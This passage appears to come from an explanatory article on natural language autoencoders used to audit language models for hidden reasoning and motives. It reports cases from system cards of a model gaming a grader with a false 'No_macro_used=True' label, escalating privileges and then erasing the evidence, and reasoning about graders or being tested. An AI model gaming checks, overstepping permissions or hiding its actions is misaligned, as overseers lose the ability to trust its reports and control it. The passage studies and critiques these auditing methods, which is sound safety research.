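The result may depend on who reads the transcript. Opus 4.8 is much more capable than Gemma-3-27B and may predict Gemma's mistakes from the text, but an auditor of a new frontier model may not have a stronger model to use. We also don't know how high the best possible predictor could score, because some effects may be impossible to predict without running the experiment.

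Karvonen and colleagues also questioned how much the NLAs had contributed to Anthropic's case studies. They described each behaviour, but not its cause, to two older Claude models and asked for five possible explanations, repeating this ten times per model. In the case in the last row, Opus 4.6 kept writing a wrong answer that its own working contradicted, apparently because it had memorised the problem with that answer.

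| Behaviour | Opus 4.1: right first / in first three | Opus 4.5: right first / in first three |
|---|---|---|
| Replies in another language | 9 / 10 | 3 / 6 |
| Ignored tool result | 10 / 10 | 10 / 10 |
| Planned rhyme | 2 / 8 | 7 / 10 |
| Repeated wrong answer | 10 / 10 | 6 / 10 |

The models proposed the right explanation at least 6 times out of 10 in every case. The test may make this look easier than it was, because the people who described the behaviour knew the cause and may have emphasised the relevant facts. Still, auditors could probably have thought of these explanations without an NLA. Choosing between them is harder. In the language case, the early references to Russian helped with this choice by leading the auditors to look for a particular fault in the training data.

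### Reasoning that a model doesn't write down

A transcript is less useful when a model reasons internally, and Bauer and colleagues expect activation oracles to be particularly valuable in such cases. A 2026 Alignment Forum post tested NLAs in this situation on about 900 competition maths problems for school students. Three open models had to answer immediately, and the researchers decoded the activation at the last token before the answer.

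Gemma-3-27B answered 45 of the 123 easiest problems correctly. The descriptions mentioned its answer in 84% of these cases, often alongside other numbers, and singled it out in 42%. In the 78 cases where Gemma was wrong, the descriptions mentioned its answer 47% of the time and never singled it out. Something resembling a line of reasoning appeared before 16% of the correct answers and before only one of the wrong ones.

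In the best example, Gemma had to find the slope of the line through (6, 9) and (−1, −5). The description included the formula, the intermediate value 14/7 and the answer, 2. But a verbalizer that recovered the problem from the activations could have computed the rest itself. That would also explain why reasoning appeared more often in descriptions before correct answers, since it is easier to make up plausible steps to a right answer than to a wrong one.

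The reconstruction score couldn't rule this out. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote imitation descriptions from the problems alone, and the best of ten allowed the activation to be reconstructed about as well as the real description did. The NLAs were also too imprecise to follow small changes in a calculation. When the researchers varied the price of a can of soup in one problem, guessing the average activation over all the versions gave a smaller error than any of the three NLAs. A larger model may do more reasoning of this kind, and a better NLA may describe it more accurately, so the results don't establish what NLAs can recover from Claude.

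### Motives in system cards

Anthropic publishes a system card for each major model, describing its abilities and the results of its safety tests. The cards use decodings to investigate questions that a transcript can't answer, often about motives. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a training task that the model had to complete without using macros. The model used one anyway and put the line "No_macro_used=True" at the top of its script. The NLA descriptions referred to a grader and described the line as a trick to mislead it, although the model wrote nothing about a grader or a trick.

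A reader can see the macro and the false label in the script, but the motive comes only from the descriptions and can't be checked against the text. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* cites another case with the same problem from Anthropic's investigations. An early version of Mythos Preview found a way to gain extra system privileges and then removed the evidence, and the descriptions characterised the clean-up as an attempt to avoid detection.

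A case from the training of Claude Opus 4.8 depends more heavily on the decodings. They suggested that the model was reasoning about a grader, which neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned. The verbalizer might have invented the grader if it associates certain tasks with grading. Auditors could check this by counting how often its descriptions mention a grader when ordinary users give the model similar tasks.

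Karvonen and colleagues looked at the card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In both, Anthropic uses interpretability tools on questions with no known answer, such as whether a model silently suspects it is being tested. Most of the examples come with warnings about how far to trust the tools.

Šekrst and Geld argue that such warnings aren't enough. Treating a description as a hypothesis works only if someone can test it, and tests are missing for hidden motives, where auditors most need them. They propose that reports separate the words that identify an activation from claims about its role, and state how often the decoder's checkable claims are false. In an audit, a claim about a motive should pass an experiment on the model's activations before auditors record it as a finding.

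For the macro case, researchers could adapt the steering experiment with even numbers by editing the description so that the label is an honest note to the user. If the model then stopped writing the false label, but kept writing it when steered with a random vector of the same size, that would be some evidence that the original description had captured the label's purpose. The random vector is needed as a control because almost any disturbance might disrupt the script.

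Šekrst and Geld also worry that a regulator could treat the absence of a suspicious description as proof of innocence. Decoding every token is impractical in transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens, so auditors have to choose which parts to decode. Even a well-chosen token may reveal nothing when decoded. In the blackmail test, this happened right next to the openly stated suspicion.
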